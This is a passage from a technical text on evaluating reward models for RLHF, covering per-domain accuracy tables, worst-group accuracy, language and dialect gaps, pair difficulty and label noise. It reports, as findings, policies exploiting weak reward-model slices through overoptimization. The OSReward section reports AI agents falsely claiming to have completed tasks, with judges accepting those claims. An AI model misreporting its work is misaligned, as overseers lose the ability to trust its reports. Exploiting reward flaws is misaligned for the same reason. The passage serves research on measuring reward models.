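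$$\frac{0.01 \times 55}{0.99 + 0.01 \times 55} \approx 36\%$$

Only about 2% of pairs sampled from the starting policy would include such a response, so the mistake could lower accuracy by at most 2 points. Real training stops before reaching the optimum, but it still moves the policy in this direction.

Some weak slices are more dangerous than others. If the reward model scores 50% on a slice because its scores are noise, the policy has no consistent pattern to learn. If it scores 30%, it consistently favors the wrong responses, and optimization will reinforce them. Mistakes also differ in severity. A developer may care much more about one response with instructions for a crime than about a dozen clumsy summaries, but pooled accuracy counts every misranked pair equally.

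### Scores by domain

RewardBench 2 shows how uneven good reward models are. The last row of this table gives the number of prompts in each domain:

| Reward model | Precise instructions | Math | Factuality | Ties | Safety | Focus | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B | 66.3 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 84.1 |
| Databricks PGRM | 50.6 | 74.0 | 79.4 | 88.9 | 92.9 | 94.2 | 80.0 |
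| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9 | 89.8 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| QRM Gemma 27B | 37.2 | 70.0 | 78.5 | 83.2 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 76.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 76.5 |
| LDL-Reward Gemma 27B | 35.0 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 76.3 | 92.2 | 91.3 | 72.5 |
| *Prompts* | *160* | *183* | *475* | *102* | *450* | *495* | *1,865* |

"Focus" tests whether the response answers the question asked, and "ties" contains questions with many right answers. All 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list score lowest on precise instruction following. QRM Gemma averages 76.7% but gets only 37.2% in that domain, where random scoring would get 25%.

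The choice of weights also changes the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a slightly higher unweighted mean than PGRM over the five domains with an ordinary accuracy score, 79.2 against 78.2. When each domain is weighted by its number of prompts, PGRM scores higher, 83.8 against 80.4, because its big lead is in focus, the largest domain, while Gemini's is in math, a small one.

Neither way of averaging gives the most weight to the domains that best predict performance. Of the six domains, factuality correlated most strongly with best-of-n results, while focus and ties correlated less. Malik and colleagues explain that none of their best-of-n tests directly measures the skills involved in focus and ties, and that these skills may still be valuable. The math domain predicted best-of-n results in math and coding especially well. Someone choosing a reward model for those subjects should give the math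 score more weight than the average.

Training data affects the domains differently too. When Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models, Skywork's preference data helped most with focus and safety, and Tulu's helped most with factuality. Combining the two gave the best average for every base model. In math, the base model mattered more, and reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat models ten times as large built on Llama and Tulu. If a developer changes the training data and the average stays flat, the reward model may still have improved on some domains and worsened on others.

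Agreement with human votes is just as uneven. In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) needed a reward model to score responses from 18 chatbots, so they checked two candidates against Chatbot Arena votes. One was an in-house model trained on more than five million human comparisons. The other was Skywork's public 8-billion-parameter model built on Qwen3, which averages 78.4 on RewardBench 2.

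| Domain | Pairs | In-house model (%) | Public model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9 | 57.3 |
| Math | 120 | 87.5 | 70.8 |
| Expert knowledge | 200 | 71.5 | 65.5 |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2 | 59.6 |

The public model agrees with the voters on 61.9% of the 891 pooled pairs. That figure understates how useful the model is in math and overstates how useful it is in coding, where there are so few pairs that its accuracy is hard to distinguish from guessing.

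Frick and colleagues tested reward models on questions with checkable answers. The 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 reward model averaged 61% over five subjects but scored 49% on MBPP-Plus, a set of short programming problems. InternLM2 7B averaged 60% and scored 44%. A preference for long answers is one possible cause, since always choosing the longer response would be right only 31% of the time on these problems. The weakness affected best-of-n sampling, where many reward models overoptimized on MBPP-Plus, meaning that with enough samples to choose from, they began to pick correct programs less often.

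### Does the weakest category predict the policy?

If policies exploit weak slices, a reward model's accuracy in its worst category should predict the trained policy's performance better than its average accuracy does. Frick and colleagues tested this with their nine reward models and the human votes on the resulting policies. They divided their earlier human votes into six overlapping categories: hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction following, coding, math, and pairs with similar responses. After rescaling the accuracies so that each category had the same mean and spread, they summarized each reward model by a quantile of its six scores, where 0 is the worst category, 0.5 is the median, and 1 is the best.

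Low quantiles predicted the votes best, with a peak correlation of 0.80. A plain average of the six accuracies gives a correlation of 0.71, the same as overall accuracy does. The result doesn't depend on the rescaling, because each reward model's lowest accuracy gives 0.79 without it. Frick and colleagues suggest that a reward model has to be robust on all kinds of input because the policy can exploit a weakness in any domain.

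The difference between 0.80 and 0.71 is small for an experiment with only nine reward models. The approximate 95% intervals are 0.29 to 0.96 for the first correlation and 0.09 to 0.93 for the second. The 0.80 is also probably too high, because it is the best result among several quantiles tried on the same nine models. Without the two Athene models, the correlation is 0.48 for accuracy in the worst category and 0.28 for average accuracy. The worst category is still the better predictor, but neither predicts well.

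The pattern also reverses on the questions with checkable answers, where mean accuracy over the five subjects has a correlation of about 0.60 with the votes. The correlation for the lowest subject is 0.17, or about 0.3 after rescaling. InternLM2 7B is the clearest exception. It had the lowest score on code, yet the policy trained with it came third of nine. The training prompts may explain this. Frick and colleagues took 7,000 of their 8,000 prompts from ordinary Chatbot Arena use and the rest from math and general knowledge tests. Few of them may have resembled MBPP-Plus, and a reward model's weakness on one kind of prompt can do little direct damage if that kind is rare in training.

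DPO is also not the best setting for testing their explanation. The reward model was used only once, to label the pairs, so a weak category led to more wrong labels in that category. The policy could not keep searching for responses that the reward model overrated. PPO allows this, so the worst category might matter more there.

Wen and colleagues looked at the question category by category. They measured accuracy and regret separately on the five kinds of prompts in RewardBench, for best-of-n and for PPO. The table shows Spearman correlations between accuracy and the share of the possible gain that the policy achieved. For each kind of prompt, it compares accuracy on that kind with the best predictor among the other four:

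| Policy's gain on | Best-of-n: same category | Best-of-n: best other | PPO: same category | PPO: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.53 | 0.68 (hard chat) | 0.35 | 0.61 (safety) |
| Hard chat | 0.68 | 0.66 (safety) | 0.48 | 0.58 (safety) |
| Code | 0.72 | 0.65 (safety) | 0.53 | 0.46 (safety) |
| Math | 0.61 | 0.34 (hard chat) | 0.15 | 0.31 (safety) |
| Safety | 0.69 | 0.71 (hard chat) | 0.53 | 0.52 (hard chat) |

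Under best-of-n, a reward model's accuracy on a category predicts the gain on that category reasonably well, most clearly for math, where no other category's accuracy predicts the gain nearly as well. Under PPO, this relationship largely disappears. Math accuracy is the worst of the five predictors of the gain on math, and safety accuracy is the best predictor of the gain on every category except code.

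Wen and colleagues suggest that prompts of different kinds influence each other during PPO. Best-of-n selects an answer to each prompt separately, so an error on a safety prompt cannot affect the answer to a math prompt. PPO updates one set of parameters on all the prompts, so a habit that earns reward on one kind of prompt can spread to others. A developer who finds a weak slice therefore can't assume that it will affect only the prompts in that slice.

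However, the experiment was not well suited to finding category effects, because the ten reward models differ only in random label noise, which should raise or lower accuracy in all categories together. None was deliberately made strong in math and weak in safety. The correlations also have standard deviations between 0.04 and 0.12, which makes many of the differences in the table too small to mean much, though the gap between 0.61 and 0.15 for math is large enough to be meaningful.

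### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Learning one slice sometimes makes a reward model worse on another, although the slices in the safety example could in principle improve together. When a user asks for help robbing a bank, the most helpful response in the narrow sense is a good plan, while the most harmless is a refusal. A reward model that has learned only to favor helpful responses will favor the plan.

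Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic measured this conflict in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using two separate sets of comparisons. In one, crowdworkers asked a language model for help with text tasks and chose the better of two responses at each turn. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful of the two. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other.

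Training on a mixture largely solved the problem. Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models did better on both sets at once and depended less on the exact proportions of the mixture. The policies also differed. Those trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness were very helpful and far harder to provoke into harmful responses than those trained only for helpfulness.

The two sets also differ in quality. Bai and colleagues note that conversations in the helpfulness set improved as they went on, while those in the harmlessness set got worse. They collected the harmlessness data this way to explore bad behavior thoroughly, but they believe it is probably a poor way to teach good behavior. A reward model may therefore reach high accuracy on the harmlessness pairs by telling bad responses from worse ones, without being able to recognize an excellent refusal.

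Meta dealt with the conflict by training two reward models for Llama 2, the family of chat models it released in 2023. One scored helpfulness and the other safety. Meta tested each on both kinds of pairs, using its own data and Anthropic's:

| Test pairs | Helpfulness model (%) | Safety model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, helpfulness | 63.2 | 56.2 |
| Meta, safety | 62.8 | 64.5 |
| Anthropic, helpful | 72.0 | 55.4 |
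| Anthropic, harmless | 71.0 | 74.7 |

Each model scored higher on its own subject, but the margins were uneven. The helpfulness model was only 1.7 points behind on Meta's safety pairs, while the safety model was 7 points behind on Meta's helpfulness pairs and almost 17 behind on Anthropic's. The training data probably explains most of this difference. Meta's helpfulness model was also trained on a good deal of safety data, whereas only about a tenth of the safety model's mixture was about helpfulness. Averaged over six test sets, the helpfulness model scored 70.6% and the safety model 64.3%, so a developer choosing by the average would have discarded the model that was better at safety.

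Meta instead used both scores during reinforcement learning. The reward was the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if the response's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. This rule prevents a high helpfulness score from offsetting a low safety score, but it depends on how well the safety model recognizes unsafe responses. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses.

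Meta's comparison also included SteamSHP-XL, a public reward model trained on helpfulness preferences. Its accuracy was 66.8% on Anthropic's helpful pairs and 34.2% on the harmless ones, so it gave the more harmful response the higher score about two times out of three. On a test set with three helpful pairs for every harmless one, roughly the proportion in Anthropic's data, its pooled accuracy would be 58.7%. That figure would suggest a mediocre reward model and hide the fact that its harmlessness scores would be more accurate if reversed.

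### Languages and dialects

Most public preference data is in English, so other languages have little weight in pooled accuracy. Frick and colleagues' 16,038 human votes cover more than 121 languages, but 8,842 are on English prompts and only 338 are on Korean ones. If a reward model lost 20 points of accuracy on Korean, its pooled accuracy would fall by 0.4 points.

In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) measured the gap by using Google Translate to translate about 2,900 pairs from the original RewardBench into 23 languages. They had people evaluate the translations, and removed prompts that had several errors or depended on concepts specific to English. Every reward model did worse on average on the translations than on the English originals. Models that output only a score and DPO-trained policies used as reward models both lost more than 8 points on average, and the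 worst of each kind lost more than 13. Language models prompted to act as judges lost about 3 points on average and 6 at most.

An average over the other languages can again hide weak ones. URM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.1, and Google's Gemma 2 9B, used as a judge, have almost the same average:

| Reward model | Average over 23 languages | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
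| Gemma 2 9B | 76.6 | 74.3 (Korean) | 77.8 (Dutch, Portuguese) |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 64.0 (Hebrew) | 79.8 (Spanish) |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | 70.5 | 60.5 (Greek) | 75.5 (Portuguese) |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | 68.1 | 57.5 (Persian) | 73.6 (German) |

URM scores slightly higher than Gemma for Spanish speakers but 11 points lower for Hebrew speakers. Compared with English, URM lost 20.8 points on ordinary chat but only 3.4 on safety. English results are still useful for ranking reward models overall, since scores on the English and multilingual benchmarks have a Pearson correlation of 0.92 across the models tested. But you can't tell from English results which languages a given model handles badly.

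Accuracy is also a poor measure of consistency. Gureja and colleagues checked how often each model made the same choice on the same pair in English and in another language. Gemma 2 9B had a higher average accuracy than Llama 3 70B (76.6% versus 71.8%), but its choices changed more between languages.

Some of the measured gap may come from the machine translations. The reward models did better when the translations were better. The benchmark also assumes that the better response in English is still the better one after translation, but a poor translation can change that. Because the labels come from the English pairs, the figures can't show whether a reward model's scores match local preferences.

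Dialects can be harder to notice than languages because test sets rarely label them. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 RewardBench examples without code, almost all in what they call White Mainstream English. They translated the prompts and both responses into African American Language, using rules that its speakers had checked, then tested 17 reward models on the original and translated pairs.

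All 17 reward models were less accurate on the pairs translated into African American Language. Accuracy fell by 4 points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model correctly scored the refusal higher in the original wording, but after translation it scored a response containing a PIN higher. The original benchmark could not have shown these failures because African American Language had practically no weight in it.

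Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the two versions of each response. All 17 models scored the automatic translations lower on average. A reward model can have this bias and still be perfectly accurate, because accuracy only compares responses in the same dialect. But a policy can write in either dialect, and it will get more reward in the favored one. Consistent with this, Mire and colleagues found that the reward models steer conversations toward mainstream English even when the prompt is in African American Language.

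The evidence for lower scores is weaker on text written by people. Mire and colleagues repeated the comparison with 2,365 authentic texts in African American Language and human translations into mainstream English. Eleven of the 17 models scored the African American Language versions higher on average, although two of those differences were tiny. Unnatural wording in the automatic translations may therefore explain part of the first result. Speakers rated one set of the translation rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. The second comparison also has a weakness, because the human-written texts came without prompts and the reward models scored them after an empty one.

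### Slices that nobody has labeled

A developer can compute accuracy by language, source or subject only if the test set records these properties. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when such properties go unrecorded in medical data. It uses the term "hidden stratification" for data that contains unrecognized subsets of cases that affect a model's training or performance. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several visually different kinds of tumor, and good results on the common ones can hide bad results on a rare one.

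Their best-known example is a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. They measured its performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it. This makes AUC similar to pairwise accuracy. The overall AUC was 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

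Most patients in the test set had already been treated, and a drain was visible in 80% of the cases. The model did worst on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because untreated pneumothorax can kill. It had apparently learned to rely on the drain, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, so it would not be there when a doctor first needed the model's help.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expect hidden weak subsets where cases are rare, labels are unreliable, the relevant features are subtle, or a misleading feature correlates with the label. All four can occur in preference data. The label "chosen" covers responses that won because they were correct, safe, clear or simply longer, and the test set usually doesn't record which. A reward model may score well on math pairs because most of the rejected answers contain obvious mistakes, yet fail on the few with a subtle error in an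 otherwise convincing proof.

Once the groups are known, the simplest protection against a misleading average is to report worst-group accuracy:

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \min_k a_k$$

In the first example above, models A and B both have a pooled accuracy of 75%, but A's worst-group accuracy is 75% and B's is 48%. Developers can also train models to improve worst-group accuracy. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, describes group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO) as the standard worst-group objective. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples, whereas GroupDRO minimizes the loss of the group whose loss is currently highest.

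Worst-group accuracy measures only the lowest-scoring slice, so it ranks a reward model with 51% on every slice above one with 50% on one slice and 90% on the rest. It also depends on how the data is sliced. Splitting slices further can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, and when slices are small, the minimum may reflect chance more than a real weakness. Reporting worst-group accuracy alongside the pooled accuracy and the accuracy on each slice avoids most of these problems.

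The harder task is to find the groups in the first place. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three methods:

- Experts can decide in advance which subsets matter and label them in the test set. For a model that detects hip fractures, this showed that it found 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. The method misses any subset that the experts didn't think of.
- A person can read through the errors and look for patterns, which is how the radiologist noticed the chest drains. This takes less labeling, but rare subsets are easy to overlook.
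- An algorithm can group test cases by the model's internal representation of them, so that people can inspect the groups with the most errors. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the cases in the high-error group had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. On a second dataset, of bone and joint X-rays, the same algorithm did not separate the known subsets well.

The third method has attracted much of the later research because it needs the least human labeling. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) clusters a trained model's internal representations to find unlabeled subclasses, and reports that performance on such subclasses often varies widely. The problem remains open in medical imaging. According to *Beyond Metadata*, methods for improving performance on the worst group typically assume that developers can already define the groups, but the failures that matter to doctors don't always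 correspond to the information in hospital records. Similarly, preference datasets often record the source of a pair, which makes accuracy by source easy to compute, but the reward model may be failing on a kind of response that occurs in every source.

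## Easy pairs, mislabeled pairs and annotators who disagree

Preference pairs from the same source and on the same subject can still vary widely in difficulty and label reliability. Some contrast a good answer with an obviously bad one, while others contrast two answers of nearly equal quality. Some labels are wrong, and some record one side of a disagreement between annotators. Changing the mix of these pairs can change the same reward model's accuracy by tens of points.

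### Easy and hard pairs

When Meta's annotators compared responses for Llama 2, they also recorded how much better the chosen one was. *Llama 2* (2023) reports accuracy (%) for each of the four ratings:

| Reward model and test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model, safety pairs | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
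| Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |

Meta could have reported anything from 55% to 94% accuracy for the same safety model, depending on which ratings it included. The overall figure is low because more than half of the safety pairs must have fallen into the two categories where the responses were rated closest.

A simple model explains the pattern. Suppose each score equals the response's true quality plus a random error, normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. For two responses whose quality differs by $\Delta$,

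$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares a reward model with another whose errors are half as large:

| Quality gap $\Delta$ | Accuracy, $\sigma = 1$ | Accuracy, $\sigma = 0.5$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.3% | over 99.9% | 1.7 points |
| 1 | 76.0% | 92.1% | 16.1 points |
| 0.25 | 57.0% | 63.8% | 6.8 points |

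Pairs of medium difficulty are best for distinguishing two reward models. Adding easy pairs to a test raises both models' accuracy and makes the better one harder to identify. On extremely close pairs, both models are near guessing.

Meta argues that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model. This is reasonable early in training, since rewarding a terrible answer over a good one does more damage than misranking two good ones. Later in training, telling good responses from middling ones matters more, as Wen and colleagues' PPO results suggest, and a test with only obvious contrasts would not measure that ability.

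Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, measured how far accuracy drops when the easy cases are gone. Their test uses single verdicts instead of preference pairs. A vision-language model reads the record of an AI agent operating a computer or phone and decides whether the agent completed its task. They ran 27 such judges on 1,019 records, which three people had labeled independently. They also made a hard set of 284 records, mostly ones on which the annotators had initially split. Failures make up 57% of the full set and 70% of the hard set. These are five of the judges:

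| Judge | Accuracy, full set (%) | Accuracy, hard set (%) | Failures caught, hard set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85.9 | 54.8 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 39.4 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.0 | 31.4 | 2.5 |

All 27 judges lost between 20 and 43 points. The three that came close to 90% on the full set lost 20 to 22, and Qwen3-VL-235B lost the most. The gap between the best and worst judges nearly doubled, from 20 points to 39.

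The larger share of failures explains little of this drop. If Qwen3-VL-235B had recognized successes and failures as reliably as on the full set, it would have lost about 6 points on the new mix instead of 43. The drop came mainly from failures that were harder to recognize. In many of them, the agent ended by claiming a success it had not achieved, and the judges relied heavily on the agent's own text. In two-thirds of all their errors, the judges accepted an unfinished task.

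Accuracy is also misleading on the hard set, where a judge that always answered "fail" would score about 70%, as much as the best judge. Sun and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge correctly identifies. Always answering "fail" scores 50% on this measure, while Claude Opus 4.8 still scores 69.7%.

### Sixteen ways to build a math test

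Pairs can also be easy by accident, when the chosen and rejected responses come from different sources. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 test designs using 14 reward models for mathematics. It used mathematics because a correct answer isn't a matter of taste, so annotator disagreement couldn't explain a test's failure to predict results.

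They wanted to know which design best predicts how badly a reward model holds up under optimization. To measure this, they had a policy write 1,024 solutions to each of 500 problems. They then ran best-of-n with increasing n and fitted a curve to the true reward of the selected solutions. Their degree of overoptimization, $\gamma$, compares two such curves:

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

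Here $f$ is the curve when the true reward selects the solutions, and $g$ is the curve when the reward model under test selects them. The horizontal axis $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence, which grows with $n$, and $k$ is the end of the measured range. A $\gamma$ of 0 means the reward model selects as well as the true reward, and a $\gamma$ near 1 means choosing from more solutions brings almost no benefit.

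Kim and colleagues used either the correctness of the answer or the score of the strongest reward model as the true reward. In both cases, $\gamma$ was closely related to how well policies performed with best-of-64 and PPO. But measuring $\gamma$ for one reward model takes more than 500,000 scored solutions, so a small test that predicts $\gamma$ would be useful.

For each design, they calculated $r^2$, the squared Pearson correlation between the 14 reward models' test scores and their values of $\gamma$. These nine designs cover the main comparisons, with correctness as the true reward and a policy specialized in mathematics:

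| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | $r^2$ with $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| One by a human | One by unaligned GPT-4 | 0.03 |
| One by a human | One by a randomly chosen model | 0.25 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One by unaligned GPT-4 | 0.18 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One by Qwen1.5 7B | 0.68 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One by a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three style variants by GPT-4o | 0.21 |
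| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three by varied models | 0.92 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine by varied models | 0.94 |
| Three by varied models | Three by varied models | 0.94 |

The first design, from the math part of the original RewardBench, is almost useless for predicting $\gamma$. People wrote the correct solutions, and a version of GPT-4 without RLHF wrote the incorrect ones. The human solutions skip steps that people can do in their heads and average 219 tokens, while the machine-written ones spell out each step and average 407. A reward model that prefers short solutions can therefore rank most of these pairs correctly without checking the math.

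The scores of individual reward models show how much this matters. All columns are percentages except $\gamma$:

| Reward model | Human vs. unaligned GPT-4 | Rewritten vs. unaligned GPT-4 | Three vs. three | $\gamma$ | Problems solved, best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant 1.4B | 95.1 | 20.2 | 8.1 | 0.99 | 26.2 |
| GRM Gemma 2B | 66.9 | 98.4 | 13.2 | 0.92 | 29.6 |
| Skywork 8B | 97.8 | 98.1 | 20.2 | 0.75 | 39.4 |
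| InternLM2 7B | 94.9 | 79.3 | 31.3 | 0.60 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 7B | 66.4 | 65.2 | 34.1 | 0.46 | 52.8 |

The OpenAssistant reward model's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 20.2% when GPT-4o rewrote the correct solutions, although the problems and incorrect solutions stayed the same. It was the worst of the 14 reward models in best-of-64 sampling. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was the second best, but it had only mediocre accuracy on the original pairs.

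Rewriting the correct solutions wasn't enough to fix the test. GRM Gemma scored 98.4% on the rewritten pairs but was of little use for selecting solutions. Unaligned GPT-4 still wrote differently enough from GPT-4o that a reward model could tell their solutions apart by something other than correctness.

Drawing the incorrect solutions from many models helped much more. With a single model as the source, $r^2$ ranged from 0.50 to 0.75 depending on the model (excluding unaligned GPT-4). With a random model for each problem it was 0.82, and a second random draw gave the same result. Comparing several solutions at once helped further, but only if they were really different, since style variants of one solution contain the same mistake and add little. Scores in the three-against-three design look low because all three correct solutions must outscore all three incorrect ones, which happens by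 chance only 5% of the time.

*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, a related 2024 paper, also found that comparing one correct solution with nine incorrect ones predicted policy results much better than RewardBench's pairs did. Most general-purpose language models scored close to zero as judges on this test because they rated correct and incorrect solutions the same.

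Kim and colleagues nevertheless warn against designing a benchmark to maximize its agreement with $\gamma$. Designs that agreed better with $\gamma$ also predicted PPO results better up to a point, after which the relationship weakened. One design had an $r^2$ of nearly 0.9 with $\gamma$ but only 0.74 with PPO results, while another design's $r^2$ with PPO results exceeded 0.83. They attribute this to measuring $\gamma$ with best-of-n, which depends on getting the top response right, whereas PPO depends more on a stable learning signal. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and recommend using $\gamma$ to check a benchmark rather than as its goal.

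The advice is sound, but the evidence for the decline is thin. The PPO comparison with the math policy covers ten reward models, whose policies solved between 26.0% and 30.2% of 500 problems. Sampling error alone is about 2 points for each. The 0.94 would probably also be lower on new material, since Kim and colleagues used the same 500 problems to build the tests and measure $\gamma$. Their design predicted best-of-16 results in code and safety better than two existing benchmarks did. In safety, however, it predicted only the ranking of the reward models, with a Spearman correlation above 0.6 but an insignificant $r^2$.

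### Wrong labels

So far the labels themselves have been above suspicion. Suppose instead that a fraction $e$ of them are wrong at random, and that the reward model would agree with a perfect set of labels on a fraction $a$ of the pairs. It can match the recorded label in two ways. Either the label is right and the reward model is right, or the label is wrong and the reward model makes the same mistake. Adding the two probabilities gives

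$$a_{\text{obs}} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

The gap between two reward models shrinks by the factor $1-2e$:

| Labels that are wrong | Perfect model | 90% model | 80% model | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 74% | 8 points |
| 25% | 75% | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| 40% | 60% | 58% | 56% | 2 points |

When 25% of pairs are mislabeled at random, a perfect reward model scores 75%, and a true ten-point gap between two models shrinks to five points. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many pairs.

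Solving for $a$ gives $(a_{\text{obs}} - e)/(1-2e)$, so a developer who knew the error rate could correct for it. A developer who doesn't know it can't tell from accuracy alone whether pairs are hard or badly labeled. Meta's safety model scored 55.3% on the pairs that annotators were unsure about. If 40% of those labels were wrong, its true accuracy on them would be about 77%.

Label errors are rarely spread uniformly at random across pairs. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) scored the same pairs with ten reward models and used the chosen response's average lead to estimate preference strength. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label more often when the lead was large. Pairs with small or negative leads are therefore the most likely to be mislabeled, so removing close pairs from a test lowers its share of wrong labels but also makes it easier.

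*CleanRM* (2026) allows for such differences with a more general equation, in which each pair $x$ has its own error rate in each direction:

$$P(\text{label} = 1 \mid x) = \big(1-\mu(x)-\nu(x)\big)\,P(\text{true label} = 1 \mid x) + \nu(x)$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the chance that a true 1 becomes a 0, and $\nu(x)$ is the chance of the reverse. If both equal $e$ for every pair, the earlier formula follows.

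Errors that follow a pattern do more than blur the results. A reward model can learn the pattern from training data with the same mistakes, and the test will then reward it for being wrong. If $m$ is the share of wrong labels that the reward model agrees with, and $a$ now refers to the correctly labeled pairs, then

$$a_{\text{obs}} = (1-e)\,a + e\,m$$

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found what may be a real case. They collected answers from 114 models on seven benchmarks, including both versions of RewardBench, and looked for labels with which stronger models agreed less. For each item they fitted a curve from educational testing,

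$$P(\text{agree}) = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ the item's difficulty, $a$ how sharply agreement changes with ability, and $c$ and $d$ the probabilities of agreement for very weak and very strong models. If the label is correct, $d$ should be near 1. They fitted each item once with $d = 1$ and once with $d = 0$, and flagged those for which 0 fitted better.

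Of about 19,000 items, 874 were flagged. GPT-5.4, drawing on the judgments of several strong models, considered 81% of the flagged items to be mislabeled or without a single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. By that estimate, roughly 7% of all items have one of these problems. Many of the errors came from how a benchmark was built. One preferred answer about business etiquette in Japan claimed that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Other errors came unchanged from older datasets.

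Most reward models did not favor the wrong labels. The exception was Skywork's 8-billion-parameter V2 model, which topped the RewardBench 2 leaderboard in 2025. It agreed with 78% of the detected mislabels, while its peers agreed with 38%. If 5% of a test's labels are wrong, this difference adds 2 points to the model's accuracy. Land and Bikel suggest that the training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that development choices may have fitted the model to them, but they can't tell which from the model's answers.

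Other evidence suggests that the original RewardBench has fairly few wrong labels. For *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), three doctoral students each relabeled the same 50 examples, drawn from those that ten leading reward models most often got wrong. Their majority label matched the benchmark's 98% of the time. This is reassuring because wrong labels should be especially common among such examples, but the sample was small and the check didn't cover the newer benchmarks.

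Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF) appears to be much noisier. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an OpenAssistant reward model that had been trained on the dataset's 160,800 training pairs. The model still disagreed with the human labels on 26% of those pairs. When asked which response was more helpful or harmless, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had matched the label both before and after training on this data, but on only 34% of the pairs where it had contradicted the label both times.

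In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong labels in the same dataset. They showed a language model a labeled pair with a similar prompt and measured how this changed the probability it gave to the human's choice. A stronger language model then judged the pairs with unusually large changes. Aligned models disagreed with the human label on 73% to 83% of the confirmed label errors in the test set, and on 87% to 95% of those where three judges from different companies all agreed that the label was wrong. A good reward model therefore loses accuracy on these pairs by preferring the better response.

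Language models made the final judgment in both studies, so some of these "errors" may reflect a preference that language models share but people don't. The estimates also vary widely between datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noise in HelpSteer, another human-labeled dataset, at only 3.58%.

### When annotators disagree

The noise formula assumes that each pair has one right label, but many pairs don't have one. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the detailed answer in a set of disputed pairs and 30% prefer the short one. The test includes every annotator's label. A reward model that always scores the detailed answer higher has a pooled accuracy of 70% on these pairs, but its accuracy is 100% for annotators who prefer detailed answers and 0% for those who prefer short ones.

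A reward model that gives each response a single score can be at most 70% accurate on these pairs. Its pooled accuracy would be the same whether it fails the same 30% of people every time or the dissenters are different people on every pair, in which case it would suit everyone most of the time.

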